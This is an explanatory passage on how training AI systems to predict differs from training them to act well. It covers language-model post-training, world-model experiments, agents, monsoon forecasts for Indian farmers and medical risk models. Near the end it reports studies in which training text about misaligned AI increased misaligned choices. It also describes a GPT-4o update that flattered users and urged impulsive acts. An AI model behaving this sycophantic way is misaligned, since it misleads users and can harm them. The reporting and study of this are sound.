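Language models are the most widely used systems that began as pure predictors. In pretraining, a model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Training uses the logarithmic score, which doesn't depend on whether the text is true, kind or useful.

A model trained only to predict text is not yet an assistant. Fortune (2022) reported that when a customer asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model might write more phrases like the request instead of an explanation. That prediction may be accurate, because a web page containing such a request may be a list of exercises for teachers. If another exercise follows on 60% of such pages and an explanation on 40%, a perfect predictor will explain the moon landing 40% of the time. Better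 prediction can't raise that figure, but a prompt that makes an explanation more likely to come next can.

### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out to close this gap at OpenAI. They hired 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 further in three steps:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
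2. The contractors ranked alternative answers to about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the *reward model*, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. Reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts adjusted the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

The first two steps still train a network to predict something. They are useful because people chose what to predict, good answers in the first step and their own preferences in the second. Only the third step rewards the language model for the quality of what it writes.

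Raters preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They still preferred it 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions and good answers. Raters even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. The larger model predicted web text better, so ranking the two by predictive accuracy would have put the less helpful one first.

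InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarizing a given text (21% of the time, against 41%). The extra training made it worse on some standard tests, including French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary text prediction into the third step. They also point out that the model learned the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not human values in general.

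### How much post-training adds

The few tens of thousands of prompts used to train InstructGPT could hardly have taught it history or grammar, so it must have relied mainly on what GPT-3 had learned in pretraining. It is less clear whether later post-training, which rewards correct answers in mathematics and programming, also relies mainly on pretraining.

Researchers study this with *pass@k*, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem on 2% of attempts has a pass@64 of about 73%. If post-training raises its single-attempt rate to 60%, users will notice a large improvement, but the model could already solve the problem if given enough attempts.

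Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that reinforcement learning at the time mostly drew out abilities the pretrained model already had. The pretrained model could already generate the lines of reasoning that the trained models produced, and the range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training went on. Six popular training algorithms gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's answers, however, did add new patterns of reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that reinforcement learning can go beyond the pretrained model if developers arrange the training problems in a suitable order.

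The distinction between drawing out an ability and adding one means less as tasks get longer. If a task has 20 steps and a pretrained model gets each right half the time, it will complete the whole task about once in a million attempts, so it is unlikely to be seen finishing even though it can do every step. Raising its success rate on each step to 99% would raise its success rate on the whole task to 82%.

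Post-training for correct answers differs from post-training for helpfulness. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compared a checker that only verifies answers with a preference-based reward model. The choice made little difference for mathematics and code but a large difference for open-ended requests. A model trained with a checker on varied web questions scored 35.1 on one test of open-ended answers, while another model trained on 46 times as many questions scored 30.3. More training for correctness didn't teach the other qualities people look for in an answer.

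### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton thinks the field has started from the wrong place. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that predicting the next token is not a goal about the world, because the prediction has no effect on which token arrives. A goal sets a standard for judging actions, and a system that acts can find out whether it met that standard. In his view, a language model learns what a person would say rather than what would happen, and it has nothing to learn from while in use because nobody tells it what the right response was.

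Patel replied that pretraining makes learning from consequences possible. An untrained network would almost never solve a hard mathematics problem by chance, so it would have almost no rewards to learn from. A pretrained model solves some of these problems and can improve from there. Patel later added that text prediction is a kind of reinforcement learning with one-token episodes, where the reward is the accuracy of the guess. That answer misses Sutton's point, because the model's guesses don't change the recorded text.

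Sutton is right about the pretraining objective, but his description fits finished systems less well, because post-training with task rewards scores a model's outputs by their results. Text also records more than what people say. A laboratory report that describes an experiment and then gives the result trains a model to predict what happened. It is harder to determine whether learning to predict such sequences gives a model a coherent picture of the world that produced them.

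### A map of Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, explain why accurate prediction can be weak evidence of an accurate world model. They imagine a game in which two players take turns dropping discs into a grid of seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. Because columns are rarely full, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. A model that is nearly always right may therefore have recovered almost none of the rules, though they prove that a model whose predictions of legal moves are always exactly right must have recovered them completely.

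Researchers trained language models on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random routes. Both predicted a legal next turn nearly every time. The first also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of origins and destinations.

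Two routes that reach the same intersection and share a destination should allow the same continuations. The network trained on shortest routes passed this test only 10% of the time, and the one trained on random routes passed 50% of the time. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the second network's directions, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets.

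In practice, the network trained on shortest routes handled detours badly. When the researchers replaced 10% of turns with random legal ones, its share of valid journeys fell from 99% to 8%. The network trained on random wanderings still produced valid journeys every time under the same test, and 74% of its journeys were valid even when the researchers replaced 75% of turns. A collection of shortest routes contains no wrong turns, so a network trained on it has no examples of how to recover from one. The same problem of data coverage limits guarantees for planners.

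Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found that the network trained on random wanderings contained a much better map than its behaviour had suggested (*World Modeling in Transformers*). They could read the taxi's current intersection from the network's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. The internal code for an intersection gave exactly the right set of legal moves in 99.4% of cases. When they inserted the code for an intersection and then gave the network a move, for 77% of streets the code for the correct next intersection increased most.

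The network's main problem was losing track of its position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the true position weakens, the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. This happened mostly late in long journeys, when the destination was still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. Strengthening the signal for the true position prevented many of the illegal moves. The network also has a separate "goal compass" that represents the direction of the destination. With the compass disabled, the network still made legal moves but rarely reached distant destinations.

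Beckmann and colleagues therefore correct the conclusion that this network had no coherent map. They also show that a map isn't enough, because the network has to locate itself on it and choose which way to go. Their detailed analysis concerns the network that coped best with detours, so it doesn't show that the one trained on shortest routes had a coherent map.

### Orbits without gravity

A sequence predictor can also be extremely accurate without finding the laws behind the sequence. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the ellipses and also applied to many other problems. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network would similarly move from predicting orbits to finding the law behind them. They trained a network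 with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in planetary positions.

The researchers then gave the network a little extra training to predict the gravitational force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had used Newton's law internally. But its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that would fit them, they got a different nonsensical one for each sample of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on a mass but not on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

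Experiments with networks trained on the board game Othello suggest that such models instead learn the distinctions that help them predict the next token and blur others. When asked to reconstruct the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. This resembles value equivalence, except that the model's purpose is next-token prediction. The blurring matters when someone wants to use the model for something else. Vafa and colleagues found that networks that kept more of the true state did better when retrained for new tasks about the board, such as judging which player had more pieces.

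Changing a network's inputs can help, as can adding more data. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits partly to how the earlier network received positions. That network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were no more alike than two distant ones. They used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise to the training inputs so that small errors would not build up. Their network then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

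Finally, the researchers limited the network's input to the most recent positions. It could no longer fit a curve to the whole orbit, and it developed internal representations of forces, though it was still trained only to predict accurately. The researchers knew what they hoped to find and chose a restriction that suits Newton's mechanics, where the next position depends only on the last few. Developers who don't know the underlying law can't be sure which restriction will help.

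These networks were small and trained on only one kind of sequence. A large language model is trained on textbooks that state Newton's law, so it doesn't have to rediscover the law from orbits. The experiments are a reason not to infer understanding from a low prediction error, but they don't set a limit on what large models can learn.

### Knowing the right action and not taking it

A language model can work out the best action and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured this with a game in which a model has 50 presses to earn as much reward as it can from several coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward with its own average. To do well, the model has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying the others.

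A standard method, called *upper confidence bound*, scores each button by its average payout plus a bonus that is larger for buttons with fewer presses. The player always presses the button with the highest score. The researchers asked Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out this method, calculate the scores and act on them. It identified the right button in 87% of its calculations. When it did, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried.

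A smaller Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, had a different fault. If its record of the game showed one button pressed repeatedly, it pressed that button again 96% of the time, even if the payouts were poor. Schmied and colleagues suspect that this tendency comes from pretraining. In written text, a pattern that has repeated many times usually continues, so a model that predicts more repetition will usually be right, though repeating an action in a game may be a bad decision. The 27-billion-parameter model largely avoided this fault.

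Reinforcement learning on the game's payouts made the small model try more of the buttons. In noughts and crosses, it raised the model's average result against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win every time. Having the 27-billion-parameter model try every button once at the start was much simpler and helped even more, and the model then played almost as well as the standard method. Its main weakness was gathering information, since it could use the information once it had it.

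### Agents with a perfect simulator

If poor foresight were agents' main limitation, a perfect simulator should help them a lot. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine image-and-text models try out an action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a place in a house, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

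Access to it lowered the average success rate of six models, left one unchanged and slightly raised two:

| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

The model that used the simulator most had the largest drop in performance. Some agents simulated the same plans repeatedly without making progress, and others misread the results. Many used the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several options. Agents that called the simulator more often succeeded less often, although this may be partly because they made more calls on harder problems. When the researchers required every agent to simulate before acting, average performance fell on all four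 tasks.

Qian and colleagues also tested models on questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. Most models used it on fewer than 2% of questions, GPT-5 never used it, and accuracy hardly changed.

In the four tasks where agents had an exact copy of the environment, an inaccurate world model can't explain the results. The agents lacked skill at deciding what to simulate and how to use the answer, which is part of planning. The two models that improved were the newest in the study, so this weakness may be temporary. On the frozen lake task, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89%.

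### Testing whether better prediction causes better action

Developers have tried to improve agents by training them to predict the results of their actions. Typically, a language model reads a task, the current situation and an action, then predicts what it would observe next and earns a reward if the prediction is close to the truth. Agents trained this way complete more tasks. Other changes could explain the improvement besides the most obvious one, a better understanding of the environment, because any training changes a model in many ways at once.

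Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* Most of their experiments used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin. The agent reads a description of what it sees and has 30 steps to finish. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model that had already been through ordinary post-training, and trained several copies on 20,000 recorded steps.

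During training, each copy wrote eight predictions for the same step, and reinforcement learning made the higher-scoring ones more likely. The copies differed only in how they earned their scores:

- With *true targets*, a prediction scored 1 if its meaning was close enough to what really happened next, and 0 otherwise.
- With *mismatched targets*, the researchers shuffled the observations between steps. A copy that predicted the effect of opening a fridge might earn its reward for describing a desk.
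- With *random rewards*, a virtual coin toss decided each score, whatever the copy had written.

None of the copies earned a reward for completing a household task. The researchers then measured how well each one predicted the effects of actions and how often it completed tasks. In the main test, the agent received a list of the actions available at each step:

| Training | Prediction accuracy | Success in one attempt | At least one success in 64 attempts |
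|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% |
| True targets | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% |
| Mismatched targets | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% |
| Random rewards | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% |

Training on mismatched targets tripled the model's success rate, even though it made the model a much worse predictor than before. True targets raised success by about 26 percentage points, but mismatched targets raised it by 23 and random rewards by 19. If the researchers had compared only the first two rows, as earlier studies did, they could have credited the whole gain to better prediction.

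Correct targets brought a modest but uncertain benefit, an advantage of 2.75 points over mismatched targets. The method's original developers reported a success rate of 32.6% ± 2.1 points for correct targets over three runs, so the gap is not much larger than the spread in their results. The advantage also disappeared when the agents had eight attempts at each task.

### What else the training changed

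The untrained model often failed before its understanding of the house could matter. On 63% of its steps, it wrote something invalid or impossible, so the simulator carried out no action. This fell to 19% after training with true targets, 14% with mismatched targets and 20% with random rewards. The untrained model also spent a quarter of its steps in loops, compared with about 2% to 3% for the trained copies. The trained copies more often compared possible actions or revised their choice before acting.

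In one example, a copy trained on mismatched targets was holding an apple in front of an open microwave. It wrongly predicted that the microwave wouldn't heat the apple, and considered using the stove. It then tried the microwave anyway, which worked, and finished the task. A mistaken action in ALFWorld usually wastes only one step, but willingness to try something else is a poorer substitute for accurate prediction where a mistake can't be undone.

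Che and colleagues also compared the copies at 710 fixed decision points. The copy trained on true targets was far better at recognizing the true next observation. But after writing out their reasoning, the copies trained on true targets, on mismatched targets and on random rewards chose similar actions, which differed from the untrained model's.

Another control shuffled the scores among the eight predictions for each step, so a good prediction might receive a bad one's score. Success fell from 37.30% to 28.43% with true targets and from 34.55% to 31.72% with mismatched ones. Giving each prediction its own score therefore helped even when the target was wrong. One possible reason is that a mismatched target is still an observation from ALFWorld, so rewarding predictions that resemble it may teach the model how ALFWorld describes things. With mismatched targets, shuffling the scores raised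 prediction accuracy from 27.25% to 49.58%, even though it lowered success.

It is unclear why coin tosses help. Other researchers have found that nearly meaningless rewards can improve mathematics scores. Every model in this study came from the Qwen2.5 family, so the effect may depend on behaviors those models already had.

### When the agent must write its own actions

In a second test, the agents saw the format of valid actions but no list to choose from. This time the copy trained on true targets did worst of the three trained copies, succeeding in 8.95% of attempts, compared with 14.52% for the copy trained on mismatched targets and 14.34% for the copy trained on random rewards. The untrained model almost never succeeded. Within 64 attempts, the three trained copies solved 53%, 71% and 74% of the tasks.

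The copy trained on true targets failed to produce a working action on 65% of its steps, compared with 50% for the one trained on mismatched targets. Prediction training gives no direct practice in writing actions, because the question always supplies the action. That explains why accuracy might not help here, but not why the copy trained on true targets did worse.

The reversal doesn't always occur. Che and colleagues repeated the comparison with a different training method, in which a model learns to match the predictions of a copy of itself that has seen the target. Without an action list, true and mismatched targets gave almost the same success rates in a single attempt (4.77% and 4.90%), and true targets did better within 64 attempts. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, true targets gave the best result of the three in a single attempt and the worst over 64 attempts.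 All the single-attempt rates there were below 2%, too low to support much of a conclusion.

The researchers also tried random rewards on an agent that uses websites. The share of tasks it solved at least once in 64 attempts rose from 34.8% to 39.8%. This shows that random rewards can help in this setting too, but the researchers didn't train a copy on true targets, so the experiment doesn't show whether accurate targets would have helped more.

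The 7-billion-parameter model is small by current standards and had many basic faults that almost any practice might fix. A stronger model, which already writes valid actions and seldom gets stuck in loops, would have less to gain from practice alone. Knowledge of what its actions do might matter more, but the result of a test on such a model is uncertain.

Some evidence already suggests a larger role for accuracy. Che and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues in which language models learned to predict the state of a Rubik's cube. The more accurately the cube's state could be decoded from a model's internal representations, the more that model gained from later reinforcement learning on solving cubes. An error about the cube's state ruins a solution, whereas a model that is wrong about a microwave wastes only a step. Because the Rubik's cube models were also trained on the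 task itself, accurate prediction may be more useful as preparation for task rewards than as a replacement for them.

As in the grid experiments, average accuracy may be the wrong measure. In *LLM-Based World Models Can Make Decisions Solely, But Rigorous Evaluations are Needed*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a world model in 31 simulated tasks, from washing clothes to forging a key. Its performance depended mainly on a few key steps, and much less on the number of steps in a task.

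### Text that shapes conduct

Predictive training can also affect how a model behaves, because some of the text it learns from describes AI systems. If a language model simulates the characters in its training text, then it learns from stories and arguments about AI what kind of character an AI assistant is likely to be. Developers may never have rewarded the resulting behaviour or noticed the text that led to it.

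In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI systems that behave well or badly. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in tests, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of such choices from 45% to 9%. Ordinary post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

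Anthropic has used a similar approach deliberately. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This reduced misbehaviour in situations very different from those in the documents, as did training on stories about AIs behaving well. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its score but not its behaviour in separate audits.

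Learning to predict a document doesn't obviously require a model to behave as the document describes. A model can continue a swindler's letter without sharing the swindler's aims. Documents that describe the model itself, or the kind of system it is, may affect its behavior because a model that later has to continue a conversation as "the AI" uses what it has learned about that character.

This complicates the idea that training for accuracy alone leaves a model's conduct undetermined. The accuracy score does not specify how an AI should behave, but the training text contains views on the subject, and a more accurate predictor may learn more from them. Bengio's group would respond by rewriting such text as records of what people have said about AI. Developers who keep the ordinary approach have to treat the choice of training documents as a decision about the model's conduct as well as its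 knowledge.

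## Forecasting systems in use

Many AI systems only make predictions and leave every action to people. Weather models are among the most successful. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI models now often beat physics-based models on common measures of accuracy and need far less computing power. Whether such forecasts help anyone depends on what they predict and what people can do in response.

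### Forecasting the monsoon for farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based monsoon forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers in 13 states. The weekly forecasts gave the probability that continuous rain would begin locally in each of the next four weeks.

The forecasters chose to predict the start of the rains because farmers use it to decide when to plant. Seeds planted after the first showers may die if a long dry spell follows. Earlier research had also found that farmers change their decisions when they receive such forecasts. India's weather service already issued a good forecast several weeks ahead, but only for the monsoon's arrival in Kerala, at the southern tip of the country, and that date has little correlation with when the rains start elsewhere.

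Most AI weather models learn to predict the state of the whole atmosphere a few hours ahead, and make longer forecasts by feeding their predictions back in. Their training reduces average error over the globe and doesn't directly target the date when a farmer in central India should plant, so a model could score well and still predict that date poorly.

Masiwal and colleagues therefore tested six AI models on local onset dates. Up to 15 days ahead, nearly all beat the historical average date, and in central India their typical error was about two days smaller than that of the historical average. At 16 to 30 days, most were no better than the historical average. FuXi's average errors were competitive with the other models', but in some summers it predicted no monsoon at all. Average error also understates how much false alarms matter to farmers, who can lose a whole crop by planting much too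 early.

The researchers chose two models that they could run quickly on current data, Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS. Google's GenCast matched or beat the other models on several measures, but it needed about 100 times as much computing, so the researchers couldn't test it on enough past years.

### What farmers already know

A forecast helps only if it improves on what its users would have believed without it. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, point out that the historical average is too weak a baseline, because farmers also know whether the monsoon has arrived yet. In one region, about a fifth of past onsets came after 26 June, and about 9% came in the week after that date. A farmer who has seen no monsoon by 26 June can rule out earlier dates, so the chance of onset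 in the next week is 42%.

More than a week ahead, the AI models on their own didn't reliably beat this simple calculation. If the ministry had sent out the models' raw forecasts, farmers who took them at face value could have been worse informed. The models were also overconfident, giving probabilities that were generally too high.

Aitken and colleagues solved both problems by combining the two AI models with the historical calculation. They counted the rains as having started only if no ten-day dry spell followed within 30 days. Predicting such a start two weeks ahead requires a rainfall forecast for about 45 days, which the models cannot provide. The combined system instead gives more weight to a predicted wet spell at times of year when wet spells usually mark the real start of the monsoon. In tests on 2000 to 2024, its Brier score one week ahead was about 15% better than the historical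 calculation's, and it kept a smaller advantage up to four weeks ahead.

In 2025, the monsoon reached mainland India eight days early, then stalled for more than two weeks. Both AI models had predicted the pause. But in 7 of the 28 areas that received forecasts, the rains had started, by the researchers' definition, before the first message went out. Aitken and colleagues left these late messages out of their accuracy figures, which is reasonable for judging a model, but farmers gain nothing from a forecast that arrives too late.

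The messages gave probabilities rather than a simple instruction to plant or wait, because the right choice differs between farmers, as it did for the two frost farmers. For example, a farmer with a second income can take more risk. But probabilities are harder to explain. Precision Development (2025), an organisation that worked with the ministry, designed the messages and tested them with farmers.

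Aitken and colleagues argue that the best test of a forecast's value is whether farmers change their decisions, rather than whether their profits rise in a single season. Farmers who buy drought-tolerant seed may harvest less in a wet year but still be better off because they avoided the risk of ruin. The test works only if farmers understand the forecast, since someone who mistakes a 30% chance for a certainty will also change plans.

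Google's *How AI is helping 38 million farmers with advance weather predictions* says the messages helped farmers decide when to plant and whether to switch crops. The papers by Masiwal and Aitken and their colleagues measure the accuracy of the forecasts, not what the recipients planted. An earlier experiment with a different forecast provides better evidence about farmers' decisions.

### A randomised trial in Telangana

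Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, ran a trial with about 1,240 farming households in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana. They randomly assigned 100 villages to be offered a forecast, 50 to be offered insurance against a late monsoon and 100 to receive nothing. They left out heavily irrigated villages, where the monsoon's timing matters less.

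The forecast came from a statistical method developed at a research institute in Potsdam, Germany. In tests on the years 1965 to 2015, the method had been right 73% of the time. Field staff delivered the forecast in person in May 2022, several weeks before the rains, with the backing of a research organisation that local farmers trusted. The forecast correctly predicted that the monsoon would start between 11 and 19 June, about the usual time.

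Before giving the forecast, the researchers asked each farmer to spread ten beans over a calendar to show when they expected the rains. Some farmers expected the rains up to four weeks earlier than others. When the researchers asked again in June, the expectations of farmers in the forecast villages were 26% closer to the true date than those of farmers in villages that received nothing.

An earlier monsoon means a longer and usually better growing season. The same forecast was therefore bad news for farmers who had expected early rains and good news for those who had expected late ones. Burlig and colleagues compared each group with farmers in other villages who had held similar expectations:

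| Farmers' earlier expectation | Land farmed | Spending on seed, labour and other inputs | Share growing a cash crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early monsoon | −22% | −9% | +2 points |
| Average monsoon | −3% | −4% | +5 points |
| Late monsoon | +21% | +31% | +17 points |

The clearest effects are the drop in land farmed (first row) and the increases in spending and cash crops (last row). The rest are small or uncertain. Averaged over all farmers, the forecast had little effect on investment, because the increases and decreases largely cancelled out. A researcher who looked only at the average could have concluded that farmers ignored the forecast.

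The effects on income are less clear. Floods in July damaged many crops, and farmers who had invested more had more to lose. Among the 46% of households that reported no flood losses, farmers who had expected a late monsoon produced 57% more with the forecast, but their gain in profit was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

Food consumption per person rose by 7%, or about 87 US cents a month. This increase is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.040), but the evidence is weak after correcting for the five measures of wellbeing tested (q = 0.249). An index combining all five rose by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.048). The index rose most for farmers who had expected an early monsoon, even though their farm profits appeared to fall. Some may have put more effort into other businesses, though the evidence for that is also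 imprecise.

The trial is good evidence that farmers will act on a forecast they trust, and suggestive evidence that this makes them better off. It doesn't show how farmers responded to the 2025 text messages, which were based on a different model and gave probabilities without a personal visit. The trial also covered only one season, in which the forecast was correct. A method that is right 73% of the time will be wrong in about one year in four, and the trial can't show how much farmers would lose in such a year.

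Farmers also need to be able to act on forecasts. India's weather service launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, 2026). That year the monsoon reached Kerala about five days later than the service's forecast allowed, even counting its four-day margin of error (Deccan Chronicle, *Monsoon*, 2026). The delay and erratic June rains left smallholders, who had little irrigation and weak local advice, less time to sow (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’*, 2026). A better forecast would have warned them sooner, but they would still have lacked water for their fields.

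### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Unlike a forecast of when the monsoon will arrive, a medical prediction can change the outcome it predicts. A model can therefore become more accurate by making patients worse off, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023).

In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with advanced cancer. The treatment has unpleasant side effects, so the hospital decides to limit it to the patients likely to live longest. It trains a model on past records to predict six-month survival from how fast each tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours usually die sooner, so the model predicts a lower chance of survival for them and the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital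 has withdrawn treatment from the patients it was helping.

Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. The model learns these rates and predicts 60% and 40%. Without radiotherapy, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours would still survive for six months, but only 20 of those with fast-growing tumours would.

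The *AUC*, or area under the curve, is a common measure of accuracy in medicine. It is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides who is treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
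| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| AUC (higher is better) | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, yet both accuracy scores improve. The AUC rises because survival now differs more between the two groups. The Brier score improves because deaths in the second group have become easier to predict.

A calibration check would reveal a problem in this case, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. The hospital might then retrain the model on its new records. The updated model would correctly predict 20% survival, pass the calibration check and give doctors even more reason to withhold treatment.

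A useful model can appear to fail when people act on its predictions. Suppose 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. Doctors use a model to identify the high-risk group and give them a drug that cuts that group's heart attacks to 15. The model's AUC then falls from 0.70 to 0.56 because the two groups now have similar heart attack rates. A hospital that monitored only accuracy might stop using the model.

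Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has either changed nobody's treatment or changed it only for patients for whom treatment makes no difference. The proof assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model divides patients into two groups. Their evidence comes from theory and simulations, so it doesn't show how often hospitals use harmful models, but harm in the simulations didn't require unusually large treatment effects.

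They recommend giving randomly chosen clinicians access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of patients whose clinicians don't have it. They note that guidance from US and European medical regulators on monitoring AI focuses mainly on predictive performance instead.

### Predicting an outcome and predicting an effect

The hospital's model estimated how long patients live under the care that doctors have been giving, but the hospital needed to know how much radiotherapy extends their lives. The treatment does not change six-month survival for patients with slow-growing tumours, but raises it by 20 percentage points for those with fast-growing ones. Ranking patients by predicted survival puts them in the opposite order from ranking them by benefit.

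More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Every patient in the old records had received radiotherapy, so no model could learn from those records alone how patients fare without it. The hospital would need a randomised trial, or records of similar patients who went untreated for reasons unrelated to their chances of survival.

A planner therefore can't rely on a model that predicts only what usually happens. Its forecasts depend on the doctors' past decisions, so they can become wrong as soon as someone uses them to decide differently. The frost forecast avoids this problem because covering a field doesn't affect the weather, and the farmers already know how well covers work.

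### Deciding what happens to individuals

Courts, schools and welfare agencies also use predictions to decide who gets help or punishment. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *predictive optimization* for decision-making algorithms that use machine learning to predict individuals' futures. One example is COMPAS, which US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Drawing on a review of 387 reports, articles and web pages, the paper argues that such systems share flaws that are hard to fix with better technology and that keep them from delivering their promised benefits. It proposes treating any such system as illegitimate by default, unless its developer can explain how it avoids these flaws.

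One flaw is confusing how likely an outcome is with how much an intervention would change it. Suppose a school can give extra tutoring to 100 pupils. One group of 100 has a 90% chance of failing, which tutoring would cut to 85%. Another has a 50% chance, which tutoring would cut to 20%. If the school used a perfect predictor of failure to pick the pupils at highest risk, it would tutor the first group and prevent about 5 failures, whereas tutoring the second would prevent about 30.

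The recorded outcome may also differ from the one people care about. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but their data mostly show who was arrested again. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and a model that predicts arrests accurately will rate them as more dangerous.

Farmers can ignore a monsoon forecast or combine it with what they know about their own land. Defendants don't have that choice when a judge uses a risk score, and they may have no practical way to challenge it. An error in a forecast could lead a farmer to lose part of a harvest, while an error in a risk score could keep a defendant in jail for months.

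The best reply is that somebody has to make these decisions anyway. Judges and teachers also make predictions, often inconsistently and without recording their reasons, and can also confuse risk with benefit. A flawed algorithm could still be better than the process it replaces. This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, but it doesn't show that any particular algorithm is an improvement. To find out, an agency would have to compare what happens to people with and without it.

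*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which the four critics later wrote with Perdomo and other researchers, calls for evaluating automated decision systems as interventions, not only as predictors. A school could randomly assign some classes to a system that allocates tutoring and compare their exam results with those of other classes. This could show whether the system helps pupils on average. A similar trial of a risk score used in court would resolve less, because even if the score reduced crime, a defendant could still object to being jailed for what similar people had done.

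## Behaviour of models trained to be useful

Chatbots and agents, unlike monsoon models, go through post-training, in which developers reward them for responses that score highly on users' ratings, on a reward model's predictions of those ratings, or on an automatic check that a task is finished. Developers use these scores because they can't directly measure whether an answer leaves the user better off, and often can't check whether it is true. Training therefore favours responses that score highly, even if they are false or don't help the user.

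Better prediction doesn't solve this problem. If users rate flattering answers highly, a reward model that predicts their ratings perfectly will reward flattery.

### Rewarding approval

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and started withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

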